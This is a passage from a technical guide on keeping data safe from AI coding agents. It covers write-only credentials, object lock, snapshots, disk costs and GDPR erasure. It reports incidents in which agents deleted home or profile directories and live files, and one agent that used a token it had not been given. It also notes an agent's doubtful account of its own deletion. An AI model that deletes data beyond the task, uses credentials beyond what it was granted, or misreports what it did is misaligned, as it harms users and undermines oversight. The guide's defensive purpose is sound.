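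| Second volume on the same machine | Survives | Survives | Survives | Depends on settings | Lost | Usually |
| Automatic backup that belongs to the volume | Survives | Survives | Often lost | Often lost | Lost | Often |
| Independent snapshot in the same account | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost | If its credential allows |
| Write-once storage in the same account | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost | Not until the lock expires |
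| Separate account | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Only with a credential for that account |

The last column is as important as the others, because the agent's next call may delete a copy that survived the first.

Losing a whole account is rare, and an agent isn't the most likely cause. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted a large fund's systems by mistake. Google also deleted the copies in its other regions, but a backup with another company saved the fund's data. Protection against the provider's mistakes as well as the agent's requires a separate account with a different provider.

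### A credential that can add copies but not delete them

An agent can contribute to an independent backup without having control over it. On AWS, the researcher can create a storage area, called a bucket, and give the agent a credential with only this permission:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::ana-copies/*"
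  }]
}
```

The agent can then upload a dump before it changes the database:

```
aws s3 cp ~/safety/1405/fieldwork.dump s3://ana-copies/1405/
```

An agent that can't delete a database dump can still destroy it by uploading an empty file with the same name. Turning on versioning prevents this by keeping the old version when a new one arrives, as long as the agent's credential doesn't include permission to delete old versions, switch off versioning or set rules that make files expire.

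The agent also can't download the dump with this credential, so it can't run a restore test. The researcher or a separate program has to do that.

The backup program restic offers something similar for home use. Its server has an append-only mode that accepts new backups from a laptop but refuses to delete old ones. Alternatively, a second computer can log in to the laptop and fetch the files, so that the laptop holds no credential for the backup.

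None of this helps if a more powerful credential is on the same machine. Crane's agent used a token from an unrelated file, not one he had given it for the task. The researcher should therefore keep her administrator's credentials off any machine where an agent runs, or at least in files the agent's login can't read.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage refuses to delete or change a file until a set date. AWS calls its version Object Lock. These commands create a bucket and lock every new file in it for 30 days:

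```
aws s3api create-bucket --bucket ana-copies --region eu-west-1 \
  --create-bucket-configuration LocationConstraint=eu-west-1 \
  --object-lock-enabled-for-bucket
aws s3api put-object-lock-configuration --bucket ana-copies \
  --object-lock-configuration '{"ObjectLockEnabled": "Enabled",
  "Rule": {"DefaultRetention": {"Mode": "COMPLIANCE", "Days": 30}}}'
```

In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a locked version or shorten the lock. The only way to delete the version early is to close the account. AWS also offers a governance mode, in which a user with a special permission can override the lock. This makes it easier to remove something the researcher uploaded by mistake, but an agent with an administrator's credential may have the permission too.

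An ordinary delete request still appears to work. AWS hides the file from the normal listing but keeps the locked version, which the researcher can find by listing all versions. If she doesn't know this, she may think her backup is gone.

For 30 days, the lock preserves whatever the agent uploaded, even a truncated dump. If the researcher encrypted the file, she also has to protect the key. A copy that nobody can delete may conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data.

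### Snapshots that only root can delete

On a Linux laptop with Btrfs, the simplest independent copy is a snapshot that only root, the administrator account, can reach:

```
sudo mkdir -m 700 /.snapshots
sudo btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /home /.snapshots/home-1405
```

The first command creates a folder that ordinary users can't open. The second puts a read-only snapshot of `/home` in it, if `/home` is a Btrfs subvolume on the same file system. A scheduled task running as root can repeat this every hour. If an agent using the researcher's login then runs `rm -rf ~/`, it deletes her files but not the snapshots.

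The protection depends on the agent having no root access, which is easy to grant by accident. Some users have set up `sudo` to work without a password. Membership of the `docker` group gives roughly the same power, because a member can start a container that opens any file on the machine. Even when `sudo` requires a password, entering it once is enough for a few minutes, so an agent started in the same terminal just after a snapshot may be able to use `sudo` too. Running `sudo -k` before starting the agent makes the password necessary again.

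Unlike these snapshots, an external drive protects against disk failure, and no agent can delete files from it while it is unplugged. The drive is vulnerable while she is making the backup, so she should close the agent first.

### A separate account

For a cloud volume, the strongest arrangement in the table is a copy in a second account. The researcher can set it up as follows:

1. She opens a second AWS account, with its own login, and keeps that login off the machines where agents run.
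2. In the first account, she shares a snapshot with the second:

```
aws ec2 modify-snapshot-attribute --snapshot-id snap-0def \
  --attribute createVolumePermission --operation-type add \
  --user-ids 222233334444
```

3. In the second account, she makes a copy of the shared snapshot:

```
aws ec2 copy-snapshot --source-region eu-west-1 \
  --source-snapshot-id snap-0def
```

4. Still in the second account, she creates a volume from the copy and checks that she can open the files.

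A snapshot shared with a second account still belongs to the first, so an agent that deletes it there removes it for everyone. The second account therefore needs its own copy. If the snapshot is encrypted, the copy should be encrypted with a key that belongs to the second account. Otherwise, the agent could make the copy unreadable by deleting the original key.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including some in a versioned bucket, and has turned on deletion protection for the database. He acknowledges in his post that a command could still switch off that protection, so it guards against accidents more than against a determined agent. He was considering separate accounts only for his next project. Until the backups are in their own account, one credential with full access could still delete both the database and the versioned copies.

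Grigorev's most useful change may be the daily restore test, because he had relied on backups without ever fully testing recovery from them. Every night, a program creates a new database from the latest backup, counts the rows in a table, and stops the database. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and leaves a recent copy ready to start. Restores can fail, as a Railway customer found. In mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway's support staff admit that the normal restore "was never going to work", though they recovered the data another way.

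### Old backups and fresh copies

The usual objection is that scheduled backups are stale. A nightly backup is on average 12 hours old when an accident happens, and Crane's backup was three months old. Recovery can also be slow. Grigorev waited a day and recovering PocketOS's data took about three, whereas the researcher could restore `interviews.db` from `~/safety` in seconds.

Those are good reasons to have an agent's copy as well, but they don't make it a substitute. Suppose the agent has destroyed the database of forty interviews, each of which would take an hour to type in again. The nightly backup has thirty-seven of them and always works. The agent's copy has all forty, but it may not exist or may be in a folder that the same command deleted. The expected loss in hours is:

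| Copies available | Agent's copy works 20% of the time | Agent's copy works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's copy only | 32 | 4 |
| Nightly backup only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The nightly backup limits the worst case to three hours, however bad the agent's judgment. A good agent's copy removes most of those three hours. If the agent's copy is poor, adding it to the backup saves only 36 minutes, while adding the backup to the agent's copy saves almost 30 hours. So if she can set up only one, she should choose the backup. The comparison would change for data only a few hours old, since the nightly backup would not contain it.

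A write-only credential can combine the advantages of the agent's own copy and a scheduled backup. If the agent uploads its copy to a bucket it can't delete from, the copy is both fresh and protected from the agent. The scheduled backup is still useful when the agent makes no copy or copies the wrong data.

Independent backups also have to go back far enough. If an agent damages some of the interviews without reporting it and nobody opens them for six weeks, a system that keeps 30 nightly backups will have replaced every good version with a damaged one. Also keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this, but it would require storing twelve more copies.

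## Disk space, running time and copying errors

Keeping one more backup of `interviews.db` each month for a year takes only 29 MB, since the file is 2.4 MB. But if the researcher also filmed the interviews and has 200 GB of video in `survey`, twelve copies of that need 2.4 TB, which is more than most laptops can hold. An agent that copied the folder before every risky command could use that much in an afternoon.

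### Full copies and snapshots

A full copy has to read every byte. At 200 MB/s, roughly the speed of a hard disk, reading a 200 GB folder takes about 17 minutes. Copying it to the same disk takes about twice as long, because the disk also has to write 200 GB. A fast solid-state drive could finish in a few minutes, but uploading the folder over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take almost four and a half hours. Many small files take longer to copy than one large file of the same total size, because the computer has to open and create each one.

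A copy-on-write snapshot avoids nearly all of this at first. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of saving an agent's working files. In its comparison, a snapshot on Btrfs or a similar system takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, whatever the size of the folder. An ordinary copy takes 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds, and longer for larger folders.

Suppose the agent runs ten commands on the 200 GB folder, each of which rewrites 1 GB, and saves the folder before each one:

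| | Ten full copies | Ten snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent copying, at 17 minutes per full copy | 2 hours 47 minutes | About a second at most |
| Extra space after the ten commands | 2,000 GB | 10 GB |
| Space freed by then deleting 150 GB of the folder | 150 GB | None until someone removes the snapshots |

Deleting files that are in a snapshot frees no disk space, because the snapshot keeps their blocks. An agent that checks the disk after a deletion and sees no more free space than before might delete more files.

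Most steps change far less than 1 GB. When agents repaired software, Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored files, which would be 10 MB of a 200 GB folder. A clean-up or a database migration could change much more.

Some copy-on-write systems share whole files instead of blocks. OverlayFS, which many containers use to keep changes separate from the original files, copies an entire file the first time a program edits it. Adding one interview to a 100 GB database file could therefore require copying all 100 GB. Dong and colleagues avoid this by sharing blocks within each file.

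Like a snapshot, staging can use little disk space because it stores only changes. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), each branch of a folder holds only the files that the agent has changed, plus a marker for every file it has deleted. Rejecting the agent's work takes almost no time because the system discards the branch, but accepting it takes longer because the system has to copy the changed files back.

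A harness can also hide the delay by saving the files while the model generates its next command. Dong and colleagues do this with checkpoints that take about 11 milliseconds. In their tests of a search method that keeps returning to earlier states, existing systems spent 39–51% of the total time saving and restoring, while theirs spent 1–2%. An ordinary session restores much less often, so it would gain less.

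*TideSand* (2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint before a command only if the agent's sandbox has reserved a lot of processor capacity and the checkpoint would take little time compared with the agent's usual commands. The checkpoints let the system stop and retry commands that overload a shared machine. Neither condition depends on whether the next command deletes data, so developers shouldn't rely on these checkpoints as safety copies.

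### Snapshot stores that filled users' disks

In March 2026, a Cursor user found 72 pack files larger than 1 GB and another 306 between 500 MB and 1 GB, which together took up at least 225 GB. Pack files are the compressed files in which Git stores its data, and these came from Cursor's snapshot system. In the forum thread *pack eating up disk space*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the system had no limit on disk use. They suggested deleting the snapshot folder, which would erase only the saved checkpoints.

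Other users replied that the files came back as soon as they restarted Cursor, in one case at about 1 GB a second. One user accumulated 122 GB in about three days on a single project, and another reported that the snapshots took 300 GB and crashed the computer. Some users saw the growth without opening a project, so the agent's edits can't explain all of it. Staff first recommended going back to version 2.5, and later announced that an update had added a limit.

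That limit may not cover everything Cursor copies. In August 2026, a user of a newer version reported 10.93 GiB of leftover packs in *Codebase snapshot staging packs leak to disk on canceled push*. According to the user's own reading of the program's code and logs, the packs came from a different part of Cursor, which prepares copies for upload rather than for undo. The user also concluded that Cursor packed the same folders again for each open window, and left a pack on the disk if its extension process restarted during an upload. Three of the packs were 3.22 GiB copies of one folder that held mostly old Codex sessions. About twelve hours after the user deleted the leftovers, a new 3.5 GB pack appeared.

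OpenCode's rules on ignored and large files keep most downloaded libraries and build output out of its snapshots. But a project can generate thousands of small files that Git doesn't ignore, and OpenCode stores those. OpenCode warns that turning snapshots off doesn't delete those already stored. According to the description of *ocgc*, a third-party clean-up tool on PyPI, OpenCode's session database also grows without limit.

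A size limit prevents this, but enforcing it can delete copies that the user still needs. deepseek-tui, a terminal agent for DeepSeek's models, checks the size of its store before each new snapshot and, if it is over 500 MB, tries to reduce it to 400 MB. According to the source code in Docs.rs' *deepseek-tui 0.8.30*, it starts by removing every snapshot more than about a second old, which normally means all of them. A user who discovers an hour-old mistake soon afterwards would have no earlier version to restore. Deleting the oldest snapshots one at a time would be safer.

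### When a copy interferes with the task

Copying can cause an outage that the original command would not have. If a dump fills the disk that PostgreSQL uses, the server can't save new rows, and it may shut down if there is no room for its log. The agent should write the dump to another disk, or at least compare its likely size with the free space first.

In one of Panaversity's scenarios, a user asks for a full copy of a 50 GB folder when the destination has only 12 GB free. The agent notices this before it starts and offers to copy only recent files (about 8 GB) or only documents (about 3 GB), to use another destination, or to compress the copy. Another disk is the best choice if the user has one, because the partial copies leave out most of the folder and compression barely shrinks photos and video, which are already compressed.

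A dump also competes with the people using the database. `pg_dump` reads every table, which slows other queries if the disk is already busy. It also holds a lock on each table until it finishes. People can still read and add rows, but `ALTER TABLE` has to wait. Suppose the agent starts a 17-minute dump in the background and begins a migration straight away. The migration waits for the dump, and new queries on the same table queue behind the migration, so a booking site could be down for most of the 17 minutes. The agent should let the dump finish first, which it needs to do anyway to have a usable copy. It can also limit how long the migration will wait for any lock:

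```
SET lock_timeout = '5s';
```

If someone else's dump is running, the migration then fails after five seconds instead of holding up other users. Dumping from a replica keeps the work off the main server, but the replica must be up to date.

Moving files to a holding directory on the same disk frees no space. If the user asks the agent to free 100 GB, it can delete files without copying them if they are easy to download or generate again, and move the rest to another disk. If there is no other disk, the agent should show the user a list of the remaining files and ask whether to delete them, because she has to choose between freeing the space and keeping a copy.

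### A backup folder copied into itself

In October 2025, a Cursor user reported losing a whole project folder while the agent was making a backup. The report, *AI assistant deleted entire directory via recursive backup loop*, includes a Python command, `shutil.copytree(source_path, backup_path)`, and a folder path that repeats itself:

```
backups\backup_1760998297\backups\backup_1760998297\...
```

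The copying stopped with a Windows error because the path had become too long. This kind of nesting can arise when the destination is inside the source. Suppose `survey` already contains a folder called `backups`, and a script copies `survey` to `survey/backups/backup_1760998297`:

1. Python lists the contents of `survey`, including `backups`, and creates the new folder.
2. When it comes to copy `backups`, it finds `backup_1760998297` inside and starts to copy that as well.
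3. Inside `backup_1760998297` it finds the copy of `backups` that it has just begun, and copies that too. Each round creates another folder for the next round to find.

Every round adds 26 characters to the path. Windows traditionally limits paths to 260 characters, so a path that starts at 50 reaches the limit after about eight rounds.

Python's developers had already fixed a simpler version of this fault. In Python 3.8, `copytree` could create a destination directly inside the source and then treat it as part of the source. Kinoshita (2019), in *bpo-38688, shutil.copytree*, changed the function to list the source's contents before copying anything. This doesn't help if `backups` already exists, because the list then includes it.

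The agent wrote the diagnosis in the report, and parts of it are doubtful. It blamed a script that kept starting new backups inside the old ones, but each new backup would normally have a new timestamp, and the path repeats the same one. That fits a single backup that kept copying its destination folder into itself. The agent also claimed that the path error had caused the deletion, but `copytree` only creates files and leaves the source alone when it fails. Some other command must have deleted the folder, perhaps one meant to remove the failed copy, but the report doesn't show it. Cursor's staff cautioned the user that a model's "I admit" isn't evidence that it knows what happened.

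`copytree` has an `ignore` option that can leave out `backups`, but putting the copy outside the source is simpler. According to Python's documentation, the function copies the contents of linked files by default. A single link to a 500 GB database on a shared drive could therefore make the backup of a small directory fill the disk.

### Losing the original while deleting a copy

Removing a copy is also a destructive operation. In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and the agent put it in the wrong place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent then tried to delete the misplaced copy by running `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, but that path was the developer's user folder. The original Reddit post, "Claude rm -rf ed my pc" by u/Ecstatic-Big5126, claims that the agent wiped the entire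 drive. But Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, points out that the screenshots show only the user folder being deleted. Both articles suggest that the agent mistook the Unix-style path for a temporary folder. That is plausible, but the command alone is not enough to confirm it.

The `~` sign can lead to the same kind of loss. The shell replaces `~` with the home directory, but not inside quotation marks, so `mkdir -p "~/safety"` creates a folder called `~` in the current folder. If the current folder is `survey`, the safety copy ends up inside the folder it is meant to protect. Removing the stray folder is even riskier. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a November 2025 report in which Claude Code created a folder called `~` by mistake, later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, and deleted the user's home directory instead.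 The command `rmdir './~'` would have been safe, because it refers to the folder in the current directory and fails if that folder isn't empty.

Deleting a copy can also delete the originals if the copy contains links to them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told a Claude Code agent to test repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly, but in the last, the agent cleared out an old test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. The deletion followed them and removed 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, as well as the stored contents of the project's Git repository. The agent was supposed to remove only about 7,300 of the deleted files. These figures come from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. An agent can find junctions with `dir /al /s` and remove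 each one with a plain `rmdir`, which leaves the folder it points to untouched.

Sebastien Guillemot lost his files while trying to automate this sort of clean-up. His agents kept leaving junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, so he asked for a script to remove it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would flag his home directory as too dangerous to delete. The script passed, but the test's own clean-up step used the same variable name and so deleted the real home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources. If the test had used an invented folder inside a container, the same error would not have deleted any of his files.

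### Making, recording and removing a copy

An agent can avoid most of these accidents with a fixed routine:

1. Compare the size of the data with the free space, using `du -shL ~/survey` and `df -h ~/safety`. The `-L` option counts the files that links point to, so leave it out if the copy will keep them as links. The copy should leave enough room for running programs, for example a tenth of the disk.
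2. Create a dated folder outside the source and write its path in full, such as `/home/ana/safety/2026-10-07-1405`. A folder named only after the time of day could clash with one from another day.
3. Make the copy and verify it before running the destructive command.
4. Save a record with the copy, in a file called `SAFETY-COPY.txt`:

```
Source:  /home/ana/survey/interviews.db
Made:    2026-10-07 14:05, before git clean -fd
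Size:    2.4 MB
Restore: cp -n interviews.db /home/ana/survey/
Delete:  after 21 October, if Ana agrees
```

5. Tell the user where the copy is, how large it is and when she can delete it.
6. When she agrees, delete the folder by its full path, but only if it contains the record:

```
test -f /home/ana/safety/2026-10-07-1405/SAFETY-COPY.txt &&
  rm -r /home/ana/safety/2026-10-07-1405
```

With a check like this, the agent in the August 2026 case would probably have deleted nothing, because the developer's user folder would not have contained such a record.

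The researcher should decide when to delete the copy, because she can best judge whether the result is right. An agent that deletes its copy at the end of the session does so before she can check the result. Keeping the copy for two weeks is reasonable for a small file, but if she next uses the data for a monthly report, she should keep the copy until she has run that report. She should delete large copies sooner, because at 5 cents per gigabyte a month, a forgotten 200 GB copy costs $10 every month.

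Deleting a safety copy in Git doesn't free its disk space immediately. Git's routine clean-up waits two weeks before removing the data, and Git's log of recent changes can keep a deleted safety branch for longer, usually about 30 days. Running `git gc --prune=now` skips the two-week wait, but it also removes any dropped stash that the researcher might still want to recover.

An agent may also leave copies in the project, under names like `analysis_backup.py` or `output_old.csv`. If one of the researcher's scripts reads every `.csv` file in the folder, it will count the same interviews twice. Another agent might search for a function, find two versions and edit the old one. Keeping copies in `~/safety` avoids both problems. `git status` lists most of the copies as untracked files, and she should open each one before deleting it, because it may be the only good version left.

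## Copies of secrets and personal data

Leftover copies in a project can also expose private data. In the rule for deciding when to copy, s is the expected harm from having the extra copy. The 40-hour example, in which a copy reduced the expected loss by 5.4 minutes, did not include s. Suppose the copy holds customers' details, an outsider has one chance in 2,000 of reading it, and the harm from a leak would equal 400 hours of the owner's work. Then s is 12 minutes, which is more than the 5.4 minutes saved, so the owner is better off without the copy. If encryption made a leak ten times less likely, s would fall to 1.2 minutes and a ten-second copy would again be worth making.

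### How a copy loses the original's protection

Many programs read passwords and access tokens from a file called `.env`, which its owner may have restricted to her own account. `cp` normally gives a new copy the same permissions or stricter ones, but `cat .env > .env.bak` and Python's `shutil.copyfile` create new files with default permissions. On most Linux systems, every account that can reach the folder can then read the copy.

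A copy's new name can also keep Git from ignoring it. An ignore rule for `.env` doesn't cover `.env.bak`, so the next `git add -A` stages the copy, and a later commit and push send it to the remote server. A database dump left in the project can reach the server the same way.

Deleting a file in a later commit leaves it in the repository's history. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software package names that language models invent, describes an example. Attackers could register those names, so the researchers meant to keep the full list private. On 30 April 2026 they committed it to a public repository by mistake and also archived it publicly. They noticed in July and removed the folder in August, but the list stayed in the repository's history until November, and a stranger's copy of the repository still contains it. If the file had held a password, the only reliable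 remedy would have been to change it.

A web server sends any file in its public folder to whoever requests the right address, unless a rule blocks it. An agent that saves `shop.sql` beside the website's files before an update may therefore immediately publish the whole database. Sansec (2023), a company that sells security scanners, found archive files in the public folders of 250 out of 2,037 online stores. It attributes many of them to administrators who made backups during maintenance and forgot them. It also saw attackers try thousands of likely file names on a store over several weeks.

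Blocking rules are easy to get wrong. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a packaged version of the website software Drupal that blocked files ending in `.sql`. One of its database dumps, which contained the administrator's account details, ended in `.sql.gz`, so anyone could download it.

A checkpoint can keep a password after the user has removed it. If a developer asks Claude Code to remove a database password from `config.py`, the snapshot that Claude Code saves before the edit still contains the password. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps each file's first snapshot even after discarding the checkpoint it belonged to. The 30-day clean-up period starts from the latest snapshot, so returning to the session can postpone the deletion. If the developer changes the database's password, the one in the old snapshot no longer works.

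Some tools share their records with other people. A tool called Entire records agents' sessions in the project's own Git repository and by default pushes the transcripts along with the code. It first replaces text that looks like a secret, but according to its documentation, short passwords can get through and images aren't checked, so a screenshot of a customer's account would reach everyone who can read the repository. Entire also keeps temporary snapshots of the source code with any passwords still in them, but it doesn't push those.

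### A customer table in `/tmp`

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to convert its 20,000 customers' phone numbers to international format. The `customers` table also holds names, addresses and scrambled passwords. The agent works on the shop's Linux server, and before the migration it runs:

```
pg_dump -Fc -t customers -f /tmp/customers.dump shop
```

This format compresses the data but doesn't encrypt it. Under the usual settings, other accounts on the server can't delete the dump but can read it. These include the accounts of programs that have no access to the database, so a security hole in any of them could expose the customers. One command can lead to several copies:

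| Copy | How it arises | Who can read it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/customers.dump` | The agent makes it | Every account on the server, except services with a private `/tmp` | At a restart or after some days, depending on the system |
| Volume snapshot | The cloud provider takes one overnight, if `/tmp` is on that volume | Anyone who can create a volume from it | When someone or a schedule deletes the snapshot |
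| File backup | A nightly program includes `/tmp` | Anyone with access to the backup and its key | When the backup's retention period ends |
| `restore_test` database | The agent tests the dump | The account that created it and the database's administrators | When someone drops it |
| Session transcript | The agent prints some rows to check them | Anyone who can read the harness's files | After 30 days by default in Claude Code |

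If the agent deletes the dump when the migration is over, the other four can remain. If it doesn't, the dump may stay for a long time. Many Linux systems remove files from `/tmp` after about ten days without use, and some keep the folder in memory and lose it at a restart. Others clear it only when they start up, and a server can run for months. The clean-up can also come too early. If the shop first notices the wrong phone numbers when it prints labels three weeks later, the dump may be gone.

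Rows that the agent prints to check a copy also go to the company that runs the model, because the harness adds them to the model's input. Claude Code then saves them in a transcript on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, transcripts aren't encrypted, and any value a tool reads from a `.env` file ends up in them. The agent can avoid this by counting the copy's rows instead of printing them.

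### Evidence of leaks

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often agents' safety copies or checkpoints leak data. The closest evidence is about backups that people made and about logs of agents' sessions.

*Stratosphere* (2023) searched for cloud storage buckets that anyone could open. It found 173,000 with publicly listed files, including 683,000 SQL dumps and 99,400 files ending in `.bak`. The count relies on file names, and some owners will have published harmless data on purpose. Sansec's figure for online stores is also uncertain. Its researchers worked with some of their largest hosting partners, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are searching for online store backups in public folders*, so the stores may not be typical. Sansec also didn't download the archives to confirm what was in them. But even if most of these files were harmless, many exposed backups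 would remain.

*SlotGuard* (2026) reports a leak found in an audit of agent session logs. An agent listed the running programs while debugging, and one program's command line contained an API key. An agent could expose a key the same way when checking whether a program is still using the database.

Figures on published code are larger but less specific. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million new ones in 2025. The personal blog Rentier Digital repeats GitGuardian's estimate that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. That difference may exist only because people who use Claude Code work on more projects that need access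 tokens. None of these figures separates backup files from other files, so they can't show how much safety copies contribute.

### What ignore rules leave unprotected

Harnesses such as OpenCode and Docker Agent leave ignored files out of their snapshots, which keeps most `.env` files out of the snapshot store. This rule doesn't protect passwords in tracked files, which is why Entire calls its own version "a partial defense". Adding a file to the ignore list also doesn't remove it from existing snapshots.

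The rule does more harm when the data can't be replaced. The researcher may well have put `interviews.db` on the ignore list to keep her participants' names off GitHub, and the harness then leaves it out of every snapshot. Private files are more likely to be on that list, so an owner who is careful about privacy can end up with no safety copy of her most important file.

Copying every ignored file would put passwords and gigabytes of downloaded libraries into the store. It is better to separate the ignored files by what would happen if the agent deleted them:

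| Ignored item | If the agent deletes it | Sensible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded libraries | The user downloads them again | None |
| `.env` with an access token | The user gets a new token | A password manager |
| The only key to encrypted data | Nobody can read the data again | A password manager, and a test that the saved key works |
| `interviews.db` | The researcher types in forty interviews again | An encrypted copy outside the project |

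`git status --ignored --short` lists the ignored items and marks them with `!!`. The user can review them once, before the first session, and name the few that need a copy. The agent can then copy those to a private folder before running any command that could affect them. Someone has to keep the list up to date, but it usually changes much less often than the code.

### Deletion meant as erasure

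Sometimes the user wants the data gone for good. Suppose a participant withdraws from a study and asks the researcher to erase his interview. She passes the request to an agent with standing instructions to copy everything before deleting it. If the agent exports the interview to `~/safety` and then deletes the original, a copy still exists, and she may wrongly tell him that his interview has been erased.

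An agent should not make a new copy of personal data when the user says that a person has asked for erasure or withdrawn consent. A request to "permanently delete" something is less clear, because people also use the phrase for ordinary clutter. If the agent can't tell why the user wants the data deleted, it should ask, since a wrong guess either loses data the user wanted or keeps data they had to erase.

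The agent can guard against deleting the wrong row without leaving a copy behind. In PostgreSQL, it can delete the row inside a transaction and look at the result before making it final:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM interviews WHERE participant_id = 17
  RETURNING id, participant_id;
```

If the database returns the one expected row, the agent runs `COMMIT`. Otherwise it runs `ROLLBACK`, and the row stays in the table. The agent has to keep the same database session open throughout, because ending it early cancels the deletion.

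Older copies of participant 17's interview may also remain in `interviews_1405`, a dump, a Git stash or a session transcript. The agent should delete the copies it made, if the user agrees, and list any it can't reach. Otherwise, the earlier command for restoring missing rows would also restore the interview.

An attacker who can give the agent instructions could exploit this exception by describing the destruction of a whole database as a privacy request, so that the agent makes no copy. The agent should accept such a request only from the user and apply it only to the records it names, so a request to erase one person's data would not justify dropping a table.

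### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs how organisations handle personal data. It doesn't cover purely private use, such as family photos at home. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, which here would be the shop or the researcher's university. The agent has no duties under the regulation, so the controller is responsible for the copies the agent makes.

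Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a controller may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The Irish Data Protection Commission adds, in *How long should personal data be held*, that the GDPR sets no fixed periods and that a controller must delete the data or dispose of it securely once the purpose has ended. The purpose of the shop's dump is to repair a failed migration, and it ends when the owner has confirmed that the phone numbers are right. The article allows longer storage only for research or archiving, as the text reproduced by the Carter Center shows, so this exception wouldn't help the shop.

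Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. One is that the controller no longer needs the data, and another is that the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping it. Exceptions include legal claims, records the law requires, and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Losing one interview out of forty might not meet that last test. Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The shop can't do this for a copy that an agent uploaded somewhere without telling anyone.

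Article 32 of the GDPR supports both making copies and protecting them. The UK version's list of possible security measures includes encryption, the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident, and regular testing. A controller that avoided backups to make erasure easier could therefore fail to meet its requirements.

Regulators accept that erasing personal data from backups is difficult. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, reports on an inquiry in which 32 authorities received answers from 764 controllers. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for erasing data from backups and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The authorities selected controllers in different ways, so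 the results don't give a rate of compliance across Europe.

The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable. When it isn't, the EDPB wants controllers to record erasure requests and reapply them to a restored system. The researcher could keep a short list of erased participant numbers apart from the database and delete the matching rows after every restore. The EDPB also acknowledges that controllers may need more guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

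The UK regulator (ICO) gives more specific guidance in *Right to erasure*. A valid erasure request covers backups as well as live systems, and the controller has one month to respond. If the controller can't overwrite the backup at once, it must put the data "beyond use", which means keeping it only until the next scheduled overwrite and not using it for anything else. The controller must also be "absolutely clear" with the person about what will happen to the data. The ICO is reviewing a companion page, *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, because of a 2025 change in UK law, so details may change.

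A nightly backup replaced on a fixed schedule fits this guidance much better than the dump in `/tmp`, which no schedule replaces and any program on the server might read. IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, lists the four conditions that the ICO set for "beyond use" under an earlier law. The controller had to avoid using the data in any way that could affect the person, give no other organisation access to it, protect it, and delete it permanently when that became possible. An unprotected dump that everyone has forgotten would probably fail at least the last two conditions.

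### Limiting what a copy exposes

Sansec advises shops to avoid improvised backups altogether and schedule frequent ones instead. That prevents stray files, but it gives up any changes since the last scheduled backup. The shop's agent could keep those changes and expose much less by running this in Bash:

```
umask 077
set -o pipefail
mkdir /home/shop/safety/2026-10-07-1405 &&
psql -d shop -c "COPY (SELECT id, phone FROM customers) TO STDOUT CSV HEADER" |
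  age -r "$PUBLIC_KEY" -o /home/shop/safety/2026-10-07-1405/phones.csv.age
```

If a migration changes only customers' phone numbers, the agent can copy just those and the customer numbers it needs to put them back. A leak of the copy would then reveal no names, addresses or passwords. The agent should read the migration script first, because if the script also changes addresses, the copy can't restore them.

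`umask 077` makes new files readable only by the agent's account. Running `chmod` after the copy would leave time for another program to open the file first. Permissions don't stop root, or other programs running under the same account, such as a malicious software package, from reading the file.

Mike Wolfe recommends the encryption program `age` in No Longer Set's *Make it Impossible for AI to Delete Your Database Backups*, because the server needs only a public key, which can encrypt files but can't decrypt them. The owner keeps the private key in a password manager. In this command the phone numbers go straight from the database to `age`, so no unencrypted file reaches the disk. If the export fails partway, `age` will still encrypt the partial table, so the command uses `pipefail` to make the shell report an error.

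Since the agent can't decrypt the copy, it can't run a restore test. The owner has to run the test on another computer before the migration starts, and if she loses the private key, she can't decrypt the copy. Encrypting the copy also doesn't hide the live table from the agent.

With ordinary files, it is best to let the user decide when to delete the copy. For personal data the default should be the opposite, so that the copy expires on a set date unless she extends it. On the shop's server, the agent can schedule this:

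```
echo "rm -r /home/shop/safety/2026-10-07-1405" | at now + 14 days
```

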